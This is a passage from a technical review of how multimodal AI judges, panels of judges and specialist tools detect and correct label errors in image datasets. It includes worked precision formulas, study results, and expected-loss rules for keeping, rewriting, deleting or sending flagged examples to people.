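A judge's precision depends on how many errors the data contain as well as on the judge. Let *e* be the share of wrong examples among those that the judge inspects, *r* its recall, and *f* its false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct examples that it flags. Out of *N* examples, *eN* are wrong and the judge flags *reN* of them. The other (1 − *e*)*N* are correct and the judge flags *f*(1 − *e*)*N* of those. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives the precision, and *N* cancels out:

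precision = *re* / (*re* + *f*(1 − *e*))

Suppose a judge has a recall of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, and inspects 10,000 boxes. If 15% are wrong, it correctly flags 1,350 of the 1,500 errors and wrongly flags 425 of the 8,500 good boxes, so its precision is 0.76. If only 2% are wrong, it correctly flags 180 boxes and wrongly flags 490, so its precision drops to 0.27 even though its recall and false-alarm rate haven't changed. To get back to 0.76 at the same recall, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.006, which is one reason to consider a panel of judges.

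Triage can help by raising *e*, the share of errors among the annotations the judge inspects. On nuImages it raised *e* only slightly, from about 15% to 19%. By my calculation from the published figures, the judge wrongly flagged about 6% of the correct annotations it inspected there. That was tolerable with so many injected errors, but in a dataset with few errors the same rate would make most flags false.

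Sieberichs and colleagues ran their method on a version of Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, from which others had already removed the known errors, and nearly all of its flags were false alarms. With the weakest image model, it flagged 4,671 boxes, and a manual check found that 48 were wrong. With the most selective one, it flagged 1,794, of which 39 were wrong. Most of the other flagged objects were partly hidden or cut off by the edge of the picture. The researchers point out that studies often test with artificial error rates between 20% and 70%, where false alarms are barely noticeable.

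A developer who knows roughly how many errors a dataset contains can use the formula before running anything. If the dataset is already fairly clean, deleting or rewriting every flagged example may do more harm than good, even with a judge that scores well in tests.

### Injected errors and natural ones

Injected errors can make a judge seem better than it is because of their mix of kinds, as well as their rate. Vasa and colleagues divided theirs evenly among the kinds, but Penquitt's team found a different mix when it compared the original KITTI boxes with its 2026 annotations. Among objects at least 40 pixels high and with at least 80% agreement, it counted 2,174 misplaced boxes, 961 missing ones and 479 wrong classes. It did not count extra boxes. If GPT-4.1's recall for each kind of error stayed the same, its overall recall on this mix would be about 0.69 rather than 0.84, because misplaced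 boxes are the kind it most often misses.

Vasa and colleagues fine-tuned their judge on boxes corrupted in the same way as the test boxes. It may have learned to recognise traces of that procedure, such as the typical distances by which a box was moved, as well as bad boxes in general. The judges without fine-tuning did not have this advantage, so the gap between them and the fine-tuned Llama is probably smaller on natural errors than the table shows.

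Penquitt, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this problem in their own work, *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them*, and tested for it. They trained a model to find label errors that they had introduced by deleting objects, changing their class or inventing new ones. The model was not a multimodal judge, but the study offers a rare comparison of the same detector on both kinds of error. The data were street scenes from Cityscapes, where annotators outline objects instead of drawing boxes around them.

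| Errors in Cityscapes | Errors in the test | Found | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected | 3,106 | 2,975 | 4,423 | 40.2% | 95.8% |
| Natural | 459 | 323 | 4,568 | 6.6% | 70.4% |

The number of false alarms hardly changed. Precision fell sharply mainly because there were far fewer errors to find, as the formula predicts. That doesn't explain the fall in recall, which suggests that natural errors are harder to spot. True recall may be even lower, because the list of natural errors came from checking the suggestions of this model and one other, so it leaves out any error that neither suggested. True precision may be higher, because some of the false alarms could be real errors that nobody has confirmed.

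In a smaller test of this kind, Vasa and colleagues ran AutoVDC on the original KITTI test data without injecting any errors. It flagged 71 annotations, and they confirmed that 39 were wrong. That is a precision of 55%, compared with 94% when 30% of the annotations were corrupted. Finding 39 unknown errors in such a widely used dataset is a success. But most of them were boxes around completely hidden objects, which resemble the injected extra boxes that the judge always caught, so they are weaker evidence of how it handles a natural box that is slightly too wide.

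The test also does not measure recall, because nobody checked the boxes that the system left alone, and it may well have missed many errors. The 758 injected errors made up about 30% of the test data, which implies roughly 2,500 annotations, so the 39 errors are about 1.5% of them. The errors that Penquitt's team counted among large, clear objects amount to about 9% of KITTI's original boxes. The gap is large, though the figures are not directly comparable because the two teams selected objects and defined errors differently.

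The same uncertainty affects the count of good data lost. In the test with injected errors, the best version of AutoVDC removed 696 of the 758 corrupted annotations, along with 46 that the team had not corrupted. Vasa and colleagues count these 46 as valid and say that such boxes often show rare or ambiguous objects. If so, losing them matters more than their number suggests, because a detector has few other examples of those objects to learn from. But some of the 46 may be among the 39 natural errors, and the system would have been right to remove those.

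Researchers can make injected errors more realistic. For *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026), the researchers trained a classifier, recorded which classes it confused, and made those swaps more likely. If *η* is the share of labels to corrupt and *T*ₐᵦ measures how often the classifier mistakes class *a* for class *b*, a label *a* becomes *b* with probability

*η* × exp(*T*ₐᵦ) / (sum of exp(*T*ₐₖ) over every class *k* other than *a*)

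This would turn more letters into memos than into résumés, which is closer to what happened in Larson and Leach's document collection. It still assumes that people and the classifier confuse the same categories. For boxes, it would also need a record of how annotators misplace them. A sample of natural errors that people found by searching whole images is better evidence, but it takes far more work to collect.

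### Mistakes that repeat

AutoVDC's first pass flags disagreements between the detector and the annotators, so it can't find an error that both make. Suppose that annotators always leave the bicycle out of the box when they label a cyclist. A detector trained on their labels learns to do the same, so its boxes match theirs and the labels never reach the judge, which might have recognised the mistake. Vasa and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but they injected errors at random, so none of those errors test it.

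Comparing similar images has much the same problem. Sieberichs and colleagues corrupted labels in two ways, either swapping each one for a random class or always changing a given class to the same wrong one. They scored the results with F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are. On Pascal VOC with 40% of labels corrupted, the method scored about 0.95 for random swaps but only about 0.6 for consistent ones. Much of this gap came from unequal class sizes. "Person" is by far the most common class, so when the consistent rule relabeled people as potted plants, they far outnumbered the few real plants. But performance also began to fall on CIFAR-10, where all classes are the same size, because images with the same wrong label ended up next to each other and made each other's labels look correct.

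A first-pass model trained outside the dataset offers some protection against errors that annotators make consistently. Grounding DINO did not learn to detect cyclists from KITTI's labels alone, so it may not repeat the KITTI annotators' habits. Its detections will also differ from the labels where annotators followed a legitimate convention, such as ignoring distant objects, and each difference gives the judge another case to check. Another option is to show the judge a random sample of examples, regardless of whether the first pass flagged them.

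### Letting a large model teach a small one

*Air-Know* (Fu, Hu and colleagues, 2026, CVPR) reverses the order of the two stages. A large multimodal model first judges a random sample, and a small network trained on those judgments then assesses all the data. Because the sample is random, the large model judges ordinary examples as well as suspicious ones.

The task is to search for images using a picture and an instruction. Each training example has a reference image, a text that describes a change, and a target image that should show the result. In one faulty example, the reference shows a cut green melon, the text is "Slice open the orange", and the target shows a sliced blood orange. The text matches the target, so a judge that checked only those two would accept the example, but the reference image has no orange to slice.

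GPT-4o judges the sample in three steps. It describes the two images and the text separately, works out what changed between the images and compares that with the text, and then gives a verdict of "clean" or "noisy". On the melon example, only the full procedure gave the right answer. *Air-Know* reports in its supplement that the procedure was 85.2% accurate on CIRR, a collection of everyday photographs, after parts of 20% of the examples had been shuffled. With all three steps combined in a single prompt, accuracy was 75.8%, lower than the roughly 80% that accepting every example would have scored.

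The small network has three layers and takes as input the numerical representations of the query and the target, their difference and their product. It gives each example a confidence between 0 and 1 that its parts belong together. The search model then trains on all the examples, giving more weight to those with high confidence. For those with low confidence, training pushes the query and the target apart if the model had placed them very close together. Because examples don't have to be either kept or deleted, a single wrong score does less harm to training.

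The sample contained 10,240 examples, or 28% of CIRR. The approach would save much more on a collection of millions if a sample of this size were still enough to train the small network.

The quality of the large model made little difference to the final search results. At 20% shuffling, GPT-5 judged 90.6% of CIRR examples correctly and Qwen3-VL only 75.8%, but the search models that depended on them scored 80.61 and 80.05. The small network may smooth out individual mistakes. The verdicts may also matter less than the rest of the method, since removing the large model lowered the score on CIRR's main measure by less than one point.

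The benefit also depended on how many errors there were. With 20% of examples shuffled, Fu and colleagues' method beat its closest rival on CIRR by 80.40 to 79.74. Without any shuffling, it lost to the same rival by 80.73 to 82.01, although it stayed slightly ahead on a second collection, of fashion photographs. They suggest that their design trades some performance on clean data for robustness. The loss would be expected if false alarms outweigh real finds when errors are rare. The same effect may explain the slight fall on one Odia test set after caption correction, if that fall was more than chance. Fu and colleagues tested only with random shuffling, so it is unclear whether a small network trained this way would detect a mistake that runs through the whole dataset.

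## Several judges and specialist tools working together

When only 200 of 10,000 boxes were wrong, the judge in the earlier example had a precision of just 0.27. One remedy is to ask three judges and act only when at least two flag the same box. If each judge flags a box with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability that at least two flag it is

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

For a good box, *p* is the judge's false-alarm rate of 0.05, and the formula gives 0.007. For a wrong box, *p* is the judge's recall of 0.90, and the formula gives 0.97. The panel would find 194 of the 200 errors and wrongly flag only 71 good boxes, which raises precision to 0.73.

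This result depends on the judges making independent errors. Three models trained on similar data may well misread the same picture in the same way, and a second or third vote then adds little. Specialist tools can supply information that a judge might otherwise get wrong, such as the exact wording of a sign.

### Three judges and two tools

*VERITAS* (Xu, Zeng and Chen, 2025) combines several judges with specialist tools to check and rewrite 95,955 training examples from seven public collections. The collections include captions, questions about diagrams and questions about text in pictures.

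RAM++ first lists the objects in each image, and PP-OCRv4 reads any text. The system adds both results to every later prompt, because multimodal models often misread small text and fine detail. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Doubao 1.5 Pro then each receive the image, the question and the recorded answer. Each model scores the answer from 0 to 5 and explains its score.

A panel of judges can agree that an answer is wrong but disagree on the correction. In one of the paper's examples, the question asks for the name of a magazine, and the recorded answer is "HoustoniaMag.com", the magazine's web address. All three judges detected the mistake, but GPT-4o treated it as a minor error and gave the answer a 4, while Doubao gave it a 1. GPT-4o proposed "HoustoniaMag" as the correction, Doubao mistook the heading "FEATURES" for the title, and only Gemini gave the correct name, "Houstonia".

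### Turning three scores into one

A plain average would treat a 3 from a strict judge the same as a 3 from a lenient one. To avoid this, the system first compares each score with that judge's usual scores on the same collection. If *s* is the score, *μ* the judge's average on the collection and *σ* the standard deviation of its scores, the normalised score is

*z* = (*s* − *μ*) / *σ*

Each judge also gets a weight for each collection:

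*w* = *σ* / *σ*ᵣ

Here *σ*ᵣ is the standard deviation of the gap between the judge's score and the average of all three. A judge whose scores vary a lot but stay close to the panel's average gets a high weight. Since a weight from a small collection could be unreliable, the system moves it towards the judge's average weight across all collections, *w̄*:

adjusted weight = *αw* + (1 − *α*)*w̄*, where *α* = *N* / (*N* + 100)

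and *N* is the number of examples in the collection. The system then scales the three weights so that they add up to 1 and calculates the weighted average of the *z* scores, *Z*. Finally, it converts *Z* back to the original scale:

fused score = 5 × (*Z* − *q*₅) / (*q*₉₅ − *q*₅)

Across all the data, 5% of *Z* values lie below *q*₅ and 5% lie above *q*₉₅. Results below 0 become 0, and results above 5 become 5.

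The invented figures below show how this works for one answer.

| Judge | *s* | *μ* | *σ* | *z* | *σ*ᵣ | *w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Doubao | 1 | 2.2 | 1.2 | −1.0 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

Without the adjustment for small collections, the scaled weights are 0.36, 0.36 and 0.27, and *Z* is 0.36 × 0.5 + 0.36 × 0 − 0.27 × 1.0 = −0.09. If *q*₅ is −1.8 and *q*₉₅ is 1.2, the fused score is 5 × 1.71/3.0, or 2.85, compared with a plain average of 2.67. Doubao's low score counts for less here because Doubao usually scores low and its scores differ more from those of the other two judges.

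The adjustment for small collections makes almost no difference in practice. Even the smallest of the seven has 4,864 examples, which makes *α* equal to 0.98.

A more serious weakness is that *σ*ᵣ measures distance from the panel rather than from the truth. If GPT-4o and Gemini regularly make the same mistake and Doubao does not, Doubao's weight falls even though it is right. The paper's derivation assumes that each score equals the true score plus random noise, and gives the expected squared error as the sum of *w*² times the variance of each judge's noise. This is correct only if the judges' noise is independent, because it leaves out a term for each pair of judges, 2*w*₁*w*₂ times the covariance of their noise.

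The final conversion also makes the scores relative. About 5% of examples receive a 0 and about 5% receive a 5, however good or bad the data are. A developer can therefore use the scores to rank examples but not to determine how many are wrong, and a fixed cutoff would remove some examples even from a nearly flawless collection.

### The small critic

Running three large models on every candidate answer takes a lot of compute, so Xu and colleagues trained a critic with 7 billion parameters, built on Qwen2-VL-7B, to predict the fused score. They used Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), in which the critic writes a group of critiques of the same answer, each ending in a score. Each critique receives a reward of 1 − |its score − fused score| / 5, plus up to 0.5 for following the required format. Training then makes critiques with rewards above the group's average more likely.

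In the last step, GPT-4o, Gemini and Doubao each rewrite the answer using the tools' results, the judges' reasons and the fused score. The critic scores the original and the three rewrites, and the system keeps the one with the highest score, so a good original can be left unchanged. But the critic learned to score from the same three models that write the rewrites, so it may give their style higher scores even when a rewrite is no more accurate.

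To test the critic, three people scored 1,000 other examples from the same collections, and the researchers took the majority score as the reference. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. If *C* pairs of answers are in the same order in both rankings and *D* pairs are in opposite orders, then, without ties,

τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*)

A tau of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no overall relationship. The critic scored 0.71, which would mean it ordered about 86% of pairs the same way people did if there were no ties. The same model scored 0.08 before training.

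GPT-4o alone scored 0.76, so the small critic is not a better judge, but Xu and colleagues put its cost at about a hundredth of GPT-4o's. They don't report how well the fused score agrees with people, which would have shown directly whether the three judges together assess answers better than GPT-4o alone.

They also tested the critics on 500 images of simple geometric objects, with errors injected into about two thirds of the answers. Tau was 0.77 for GPT-4o and 0.60 for the GRPO critic, but only 0.28 for a critic trained to imitate GPT-4o's scores and reasons directly. This critic had been nearly as good on familiar data, with a tau of 0.68. People may therefore need to recheck a small critic whenever the type of data changes.

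### What each part contributed

Xu and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on different versions of the data and tested it on six benchmarks. MME consists of yes/no questions about images, OCR-VQA tests reading, and MM-Vet has 16 kinds of open-ended question. MathVista covers mathematics, MMT-bench covers 32 broad tasks, and POPE tests whether the model reports objects that are not in the image.

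| Training data | MME | OCR-VQA | MM-Vet | MathVista | MMT-bench | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,680.9 | 57.8 | 50.8 | 57.3 | 0.625 | 87.97 |
| Low-scored examples deleted | 1,669.3 | 71.9 | 52.6 | 58.6 | 0.633 | 87.41 |
| One judge, no tools | 1,681.5 | 60.4 | 50.8 | 57.2 | 0.629 | 84.75 |
| One judge with tools | 1,692.4 | 70.6 | 50.8 | 57.0 | 0.631 | 85.46 |
| Three judges, plain average | 1,694.2 | 70.9 | 55.4 | 57.6 | 0.633 | 86.31 |
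| Three open-weight judges | 1,686.1 | 64.3 | 50.2 | 56.6 | 0.625 | 85.28 |
| Full system | 1,695.1 | 72.1 | 57.1 | 59.1 | 0.645 | 87.91 |

The paper's headline result is an average gain of 7.4 in accuracy over the six benchmarks, but the table does not support that number. The benchmarks use different scales. MME adds up points from 14 subtests worth up to 200 each, MMT-bench runs from 0 to 1, and the others run from 0 to 100. Averaging the raw differences anyway gives 6.1. When all scores are converted to percentages, the MME gain of 14.2 points becomes about 0.5 and the average gain is about 4.2. More than half of the average gain comes from OCR-VQA.

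Deletion alone achieved nearly all of the OCR-VQA gain. Removing the 46% of examples with the lowest fused scores raised OCR-VQA by 14.1 points, compared with 14.35 for the full system. The rewrites added almost nothing to text reading but mattered more on MM-Vet, where deletion gained 1.8 points and the full system gained 6.4. Deletion also lowered the MME score slightly, perhaps because it removed useful variety along with the errors. The comparison is a little unfair to deletion because each model trained for one pass through its data, so the model with the smaller dataset trained only about half as much.

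The tools helped mostly with reading text in images. Giving a single judge the object list and the recognised text raised the OCR-VQA score by 10.1 points and left the MM-Vet score unchanged. Replacing that judge with the full system raised MM-Vet by a further 6.3 points and OCR-VQA by 1.6. But the full system also chooses from three rewrites instead of one, so the gain may come from the wider choice as much as from better judgement.

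A plain average of the three scores provided 4.6 of those 6.3 points on MM-Vet, and the weighting formula added the other 1.7. MM-Vet has only 218 questions, so 1.7 points is about four questions, and the paper reports no repeated runs. But the formula scored higher than the plain average on all six benchmarks, which is modest evidence in its favour.

The quality of the judges seems to matter more than their number. Three open-weight models in the same full system produced worse results than the single judge with tools on every benchmark. On MM-Vet, MathVista and POPE, their results were also worse than those from the original data.

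No version improved the POPE score. A single judge without tools lowered it by 3.2 points, which suggests that its rewrites trained the model to report objects that weren't there. The full system recovered almost all of this loss, scoring 87.91, just below the original 87.97. The paper describes the resulting data as "hallucination-free", but this result doesn't support that claim.

### Giving each juror a different question

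The three judges in VERITAS all answer the same question about the same image. Refer-Judge, the system presented in *Jury-and-Judge Chain-of-Thought for Uncovering Toxic Data in 3D Visual Grounding* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), instead divides the evidence between "jurors". It checks descriptions of objects in 3D scans of rooms. Each description must identify exactly one object, so "the brown chair by the table" is a bad annotation if two brown chairs stand there.

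Annotators can easily make such errors because they work from sparse 3D points and separate photographs that each show only part of the room. In a sample of 3,001 annotations, Huang and colleagues found that errors became more common as scenes grew more complex. In some complex scenes, fewer than half of the annotations received high confidence.

One juror checks descriptions of the same object for contradictions. Another examines views that show the target and scores how well the description distinguishes it. A third examines views of other objects that might fit the description. The jurors also score the description for uniqueness. A judge then combines their scores and explanations, lists what remains uncertain and re-examines the evidence with fuller views of the scene. It follows several lines of reasoning before giving a final score.

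This division suits the task, because an image of one brown chair can't show whether there is another across the room. Refer-Judge needs no special training and works with various base models, and better base models give better results. However, dividing the work does not make the jurors independent. If one model plays every role, a weakness in its vision can affect all the jurors.

Huang and colleagues report that the system is slightly worse than human experts at judging annotations. Removing the flagged examples from ScanRefer, a collection of 51,583 descriptions, improved every 3D model they trained on the remaining data. The improvement was larger on test data cleaned in the same way. On the flagged test examples, though, a model trained on the original data did better than one trained on the cleaned data.

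They attribute this to bad habits that the original model had learned from bad annotations. That is plausible, but some of the flagged descriptions may have been correct and just difficult. Removing similar ones from training would then make a model worse at them. People would need to check the flagged test examples to find out which explanation is right.

### Voting on individual words

When a judge gives only one verdict on a whole caption, the corrector has to work out which words to change. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026*, by Vázquez, Li and colleagues (2026), describes a contest in which systems had to mark the exact characters in an answer that the image did not support. They also had to name the kind of error, such as an invented object, misread text or a wrong count. The 27 teams worked on answers in English, French, Italian and Chinese.

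*Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues, 2026) used a committee of five judges. The team fine-tuned four models, each on a different sample of the training data so that their mistakes would be less alike. The fifth, an untuned Gemma 4, received six worked examples in its prompt. The judges often chose different boundaries for the same error, so the team counted votes character by character.

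The system drops any character with fewer than two votes. For the rest, it adds the confidences of the judges that flagged the character and divides by five, the total number of judges. If two judges flag a word with confidences of 0.67 and 0.33, the committee's confidence is 0.20. Dividing by two instead would give 0.50, the same as if all five judges had flagged the word with an average confidence of 0.50.

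The table shows how the number of votes required affected the results on held-out data, averaged over the four languages. Correlation measures how closely the system's confidence follows the share of human annotators who marked each character. Overlap is the intersection over union (IoU) between the characters the system marked and those people marked.

| System | Correlation | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
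| Best single judge (fine-tuned Gemma 4) | 0.474 | 0.426 |
| Committee, at least 1 vote | 0.468 | 0.411 |
| Committee, at least 2 votes | 0.505 | 0.449 |
| Committee, at least 3 votes | 0.487 | 0.428 |
| Committee, at least 4 votes | 0.451 | 0.396 |

Requiring two votes out of five worked better than requiring a majority. The gap was larger on the contest's hidden test set, where the correlation was 0.573 with two votes and 0.537 with three. The two-vote committee ranked first on correlation in French, Italian and Chinese and second in English.

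The best threshold depends on what the system has to match. Each answer had three annotators, and the reference included every character that any of them had marked. Depending on the language, 80% to 86% of these characters had been marked by only one annotator, so a lenient committee fits the reference better. A system that accepts a rewrite when either of two judges approves is lenient in a similar way. For automatic rewriting, where a false flag can damage a good caption, a developer might require more votes.

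The committee's votes also gave some information about human disagreement. When all five judges flagged a character, an average of 2.07 of the three annotators had marked it, compared with 0.45 when only one judge did. But the judges' agreement with the annotators was far from complete, even though this was one of the contest's best systems. Ehsan and colleagues' figures imply that about 45% of the annotators' marks fell on characters that no judge flagged, and only about 30% on characters that at least two judges flagged.

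The team also built probes, small networks that check a model's internal activations for signs of invented content. The probes did about as well as individual judges on overlap, but adding them to the committee brought no overall improvement because their errors were too similar to those of the judges.

### When judges make the same mistakes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the cost of shared errors using nine language models from seven families. They decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the reference was the majority answer of 100 people. If *k* is the number of judges and *ρ* the average correlation between their errors, the number of effective votes is

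*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

The correlation between judges was 0.39, so nine judges were equivalent to only 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similar judges could not raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, whereas independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Kohli deliberately included sentences on which people disagree, but item difficulty explained only about 7% of the shortfall in the main test. In a second dataset, the best judge was right 84.2% of the time and the panel 77.7%.

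The best models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), examined more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones shared more of their errors. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random.

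*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found the same pattern in newer judges that picked the better of two written answers. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. Together they were equivalent to 1.4 independent votes, and their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time.

The effect on data correction can be large. Suppose each of three judges still has a false-alarm rate of 5%, but all three wrongly flag the same 3% of good boxes, perhaps because the object is half hidden. They also all miss the same 6% of wrong boxes, and their other mistakes are independent. The correlation between their errors is then just under 0.6, close to what Hossain and colleagues measured. For 10,000 boxes with 200 errors, the results are as follows.

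| | One judge | Three judges, independent errors | Three judges, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 180 | 194 | 187 |
| Good boxes flagged | 490 | 71 | 306 |
| Precision | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.38 |

The panel is still better than one judge, but it loses most of the expected gain in precision and costs three times as much to run.

Mixing strong and weak models can reduce shared errors. Hossain and colleagues added five small open-weight judges to six leading ones and raised the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority was right only 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong judges alone. On a second dataset, which covered safety, the mixed panel had the most accurate majority of any they tried. Weak judges make different mistakes but also more of them, so the number of effective votes does not predict a panel's accuracy.

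These three studies used text without images, so their correlations may not carry over exactly to multimodal judges, which can also misread the same image. Tools can create shared errors too. In VERITAS, all three judges receive the same recognised text, so if the text recognition tool mistakes a 3 for an 8, all three may reject a correct answer. The prompt includes a warning that the recognised text may contain mistakes, but nobody has measured how well the warning works. Giving the text to only one or two of the judges would keep its errors from the others, but the others would then read small print less well.

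A developer can test a panel before relying on it. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy, find the mistakes that judges share and choose a voting rule. The same examples can show whether the panel beats its best member. The set should include cases where all the judges agree, because checking only disagreements would miss the mistakes that every judge makes. Kohli's nine judges were wrong in 9% of the cases where they were unanimous.

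## Choosing between keeping, rewriting, deleting and asking a person

A flag makes it more likely that an example is wrong but doesn't prove it, even when several judges agree. The system must then keep the example, rewrite it, delete it or send it to a person. The best choice depends partly on the type of error, which determines which tool could fix it and whether the fix needs the image. It also depends on the judge's confidence, which indicates how likely the example is to be wrong, and on how much each option costs and what errors it leaves behind or creates.

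### Errors sent to the wrong tool

A judge can correctly flag an example as wrong but misidentify the error. In Betala and colleagues' system, this mistake would send the caption to the wrong corrector.

Sending a caption that needs the image to a text-only translator is a worse mistake than sending an ordinary mistranslation to a corrector that sees the image. The translator may repeat an error like the one with "dish", and the dataset then lists the caption as corrected. The corrector can still fix an ordinary mistranslation, although it costs more to run and may write less natural Hindi than a translation tool.

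Suppose a text-only tool fails on 10% of the errors that can be fixed from the text alone and 60% of those that need the image. An image-based corrector fails on 15% of both, and its extra running cost is equivalent to 0.02 of an error. If *q* is the probability that the fix needs the image, the expected loss is 0.10 + 0.50*q* for the text-only tool and 0.17 for the image-based corrector. The text-only tool is therefore the better choice only when *q* is below 0.14, which means the judge must be fairly sure that the fix doesn't need the image.

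Models often get the type of error wrong. *MMErroR* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to insert one mistake into each of 1,997 worked answers to questions about images. It then had 12 multimodal models classify each mistake as misreading the image, misusing knowledge, misunderstanding the question or reasoning badly. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, chose the right type 67% of the time, compared with 76% to 90% for human experts and 23% for random guessing. When the models could also answer "no error", the best score fell to 61%.

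Newer models probably do better, and a five-word caption is simpler than a worked answer in physics. But experts had removed every item that could plausibly belong to more than one error type, and real errors often belong to several. Shi and colleagues also found that models were worse at answering the original question when they had misclassified the error. So if the same model judges and rewrites, the examples it misroutes may be the ones it is least able to fix.

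A judge can also understate an error. *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian test of how well models remember facts about a user, reports 96 mistakes by DeepSeek-R1 as a judge of text answers. In 30 of them, the judge called a wrong answer merely incomplete. A corrector that acted on this verdict would add detail to a false answer.

Some systems use the type of error to decide when to involve a person. *Active Label Cleaning for Reliable Detection of Electron Dense Deposits* (2026) describes one for medical microscope images. The system compares each label with the output of two detection models, corrects some errors automatically and sends the complex ones to pathologists, with the models' detections as suggestions.

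### The route with the lowest expected loss

After choosing a corrector, the system still has to decide whether to use it. The standard rule is to take the action with the lowest expected loss, which is the average of the losses from its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

Let *p* be the probability that the example is wrong, and count each wrong example in the final training data as a loss of 1. Suppose that rewriting fails on 15% of wrong examples and spoils 30% of correct ones. A check by a reliable person costs 0.2, which means that the developer would pay for five checks to remove one error. The expected losses are:

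- keep: *p*
- rewrite: 0.15*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*) = 0.3 − 0.15*p*
- ask a person: 0.2

Keeping has the lowest expected loss when *p* is below 0.2, asking a person has the lowest from 0.2 to about 0.67, and rewriting has the lowest above that. At *p* = 0.5, for example, the expected loss is 0.5 for keeping, 0.225 for rewriting and 0.2 for asking. The expected loss from rewriting falls as *p* rises because there is less chance of spoiling a good example. If nobody is available to check, the system should switch from keeping to rewriting at *p* = 0.26.

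The rule can lead to different actions for the same judge on different datasets. The judge in the earlier example had a precision of 0.76 when 15% of 10,000 boxes were wrong, so without further information its flags would justify rewriting. When only 2% were wrong, its precision was 0.27, and the flagged boxes should go to a person because rewriting them all would barely reduce the number of errors. Of the 670 flagged boxes, 180 were wrong and 490 were good. Rewriting would leave 27 of the wrong boxes wrong and spoil 147 of the good ones, for a total of 174 wrong boxes instead of 180.

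*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves a simpler version of the rule for a model that must either act on its own answer or hand the case to a person. If the person's labour costs *c*ₗ and an error costs *c*ᵥ, the model should act only when its probability of being right is at least 1 − *c*ₗ/*c*ᵥ. When *c*ₗ is 0.2 and *c*ᵥ is 1, this threshold is 0.8, the same boundary as keeping an example only when *p* is below 0.2.

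Deleting an example incurs a fixed loss *d*, the value of the correct example that the dataset now lacks. If *d* is above 0.2, asking a reliable person is always better than deleting. If *d* is below 0.15, deleting is better than rewriting at every value of *p*, because even when an example is certain to contain an error, the error has a 15% chance of surviving a rewrite. Between these thresholds, deleting and rewriting are each best for some values of *p*. With *d* = 0.18, for example, the system should keep examples with *p* below 0.18, delete those with *p* between 0.18 and 0.8, and rewrite the rest. A human check may be worthwhile for the only photograph of an unusual vehicle, since losing it would matter more to a large dataset than losing one of many photographs of cars.

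People also make mistakes. If a person gives the wrong answer for a share *e* of examples, whether the examples were originally right or wrong, the expected loss from asking is 0.2 + *e*. The range in which asking is the best choice shrinks quickly as *e* grows.

| Person's error rate | Keep | Ask a person | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | below 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.67 | above 0.67 |
| 2% | below 0.22 | 0.22 to 0.53 | above 0.53 |
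| 5% | below 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.33 | above 0.33 |
| 7% | below 0.26 | never | above 0.26 |

The zone where asking a person is the best choice disappears when the person's error rate reaches about 6%. This threshold depends on the assumed price of a check and the quality of the corrector. For instance, if the corrector spoiled 60% of good examples, a person who was wrong 7% of the time would still be worth asking.

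Some examples may also take more work for people to check than others. *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (2021) describes a method that collects new labels for an image until one has a majority, so ambiguous images need more labels and use more of the budget. The method therefore ranks images by both how likely their labels are to be wrong and how ambiguous they seem.

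### What the confidence score has to mean

The rule needs a real probability, and a judge's confidence score may not be one. A judge is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the verdicts it gives with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. In that case, *p* equals the confidence when the judge flags an example and 1 minus the confidence when it approves one. An approval with a confidence of 0.7 has a *p* of 0.3 and should also go to a person, although a system that reviews only flags would keep the example.

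DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also prove that a constant bias in the model's probabilities raises the expected cost, and that a larger bias raises it more. In the example above, a judge that understates *p* by 0.15 would lead the system to keep examples whose real *p* is as high as 0.35. Calibration also affects whether a cutoff such as Betala and colleagues' 0.7 makes sense. If a flag at 0.65 had a 65% chance of being right, leaving the caption unchanged would be the worst of the three options. The cutoff is easier to defend if the judge is overconfident and such flags are right much less often.

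A developer can test a judge's confidence scores by having people check a sample from each confidence range without seeing its verdicts. The invented results below show how this works.

| Judge's stated *p* | Examples checked | Actually wrong | Observed *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 62 | 0.62 |
| 0.80 | 100 | 34 | 0.34 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 22 | 0.22 |
| 0.10 | 100 | 4 | 0.04 |

The developer then uses the observed values instead of the stated ones. If the person is reliable and asking them has a cost of 0.2, the first three groups should all go to a person. Under the stated values, the first two would have gone to the corrector.

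A common summary is the expected calibration error, the average gap between the stated and observed values, weighted by the number of examples in each group:

calibration error = sum over groups of (*n*ᵍ / *N*) × |stated − observed|

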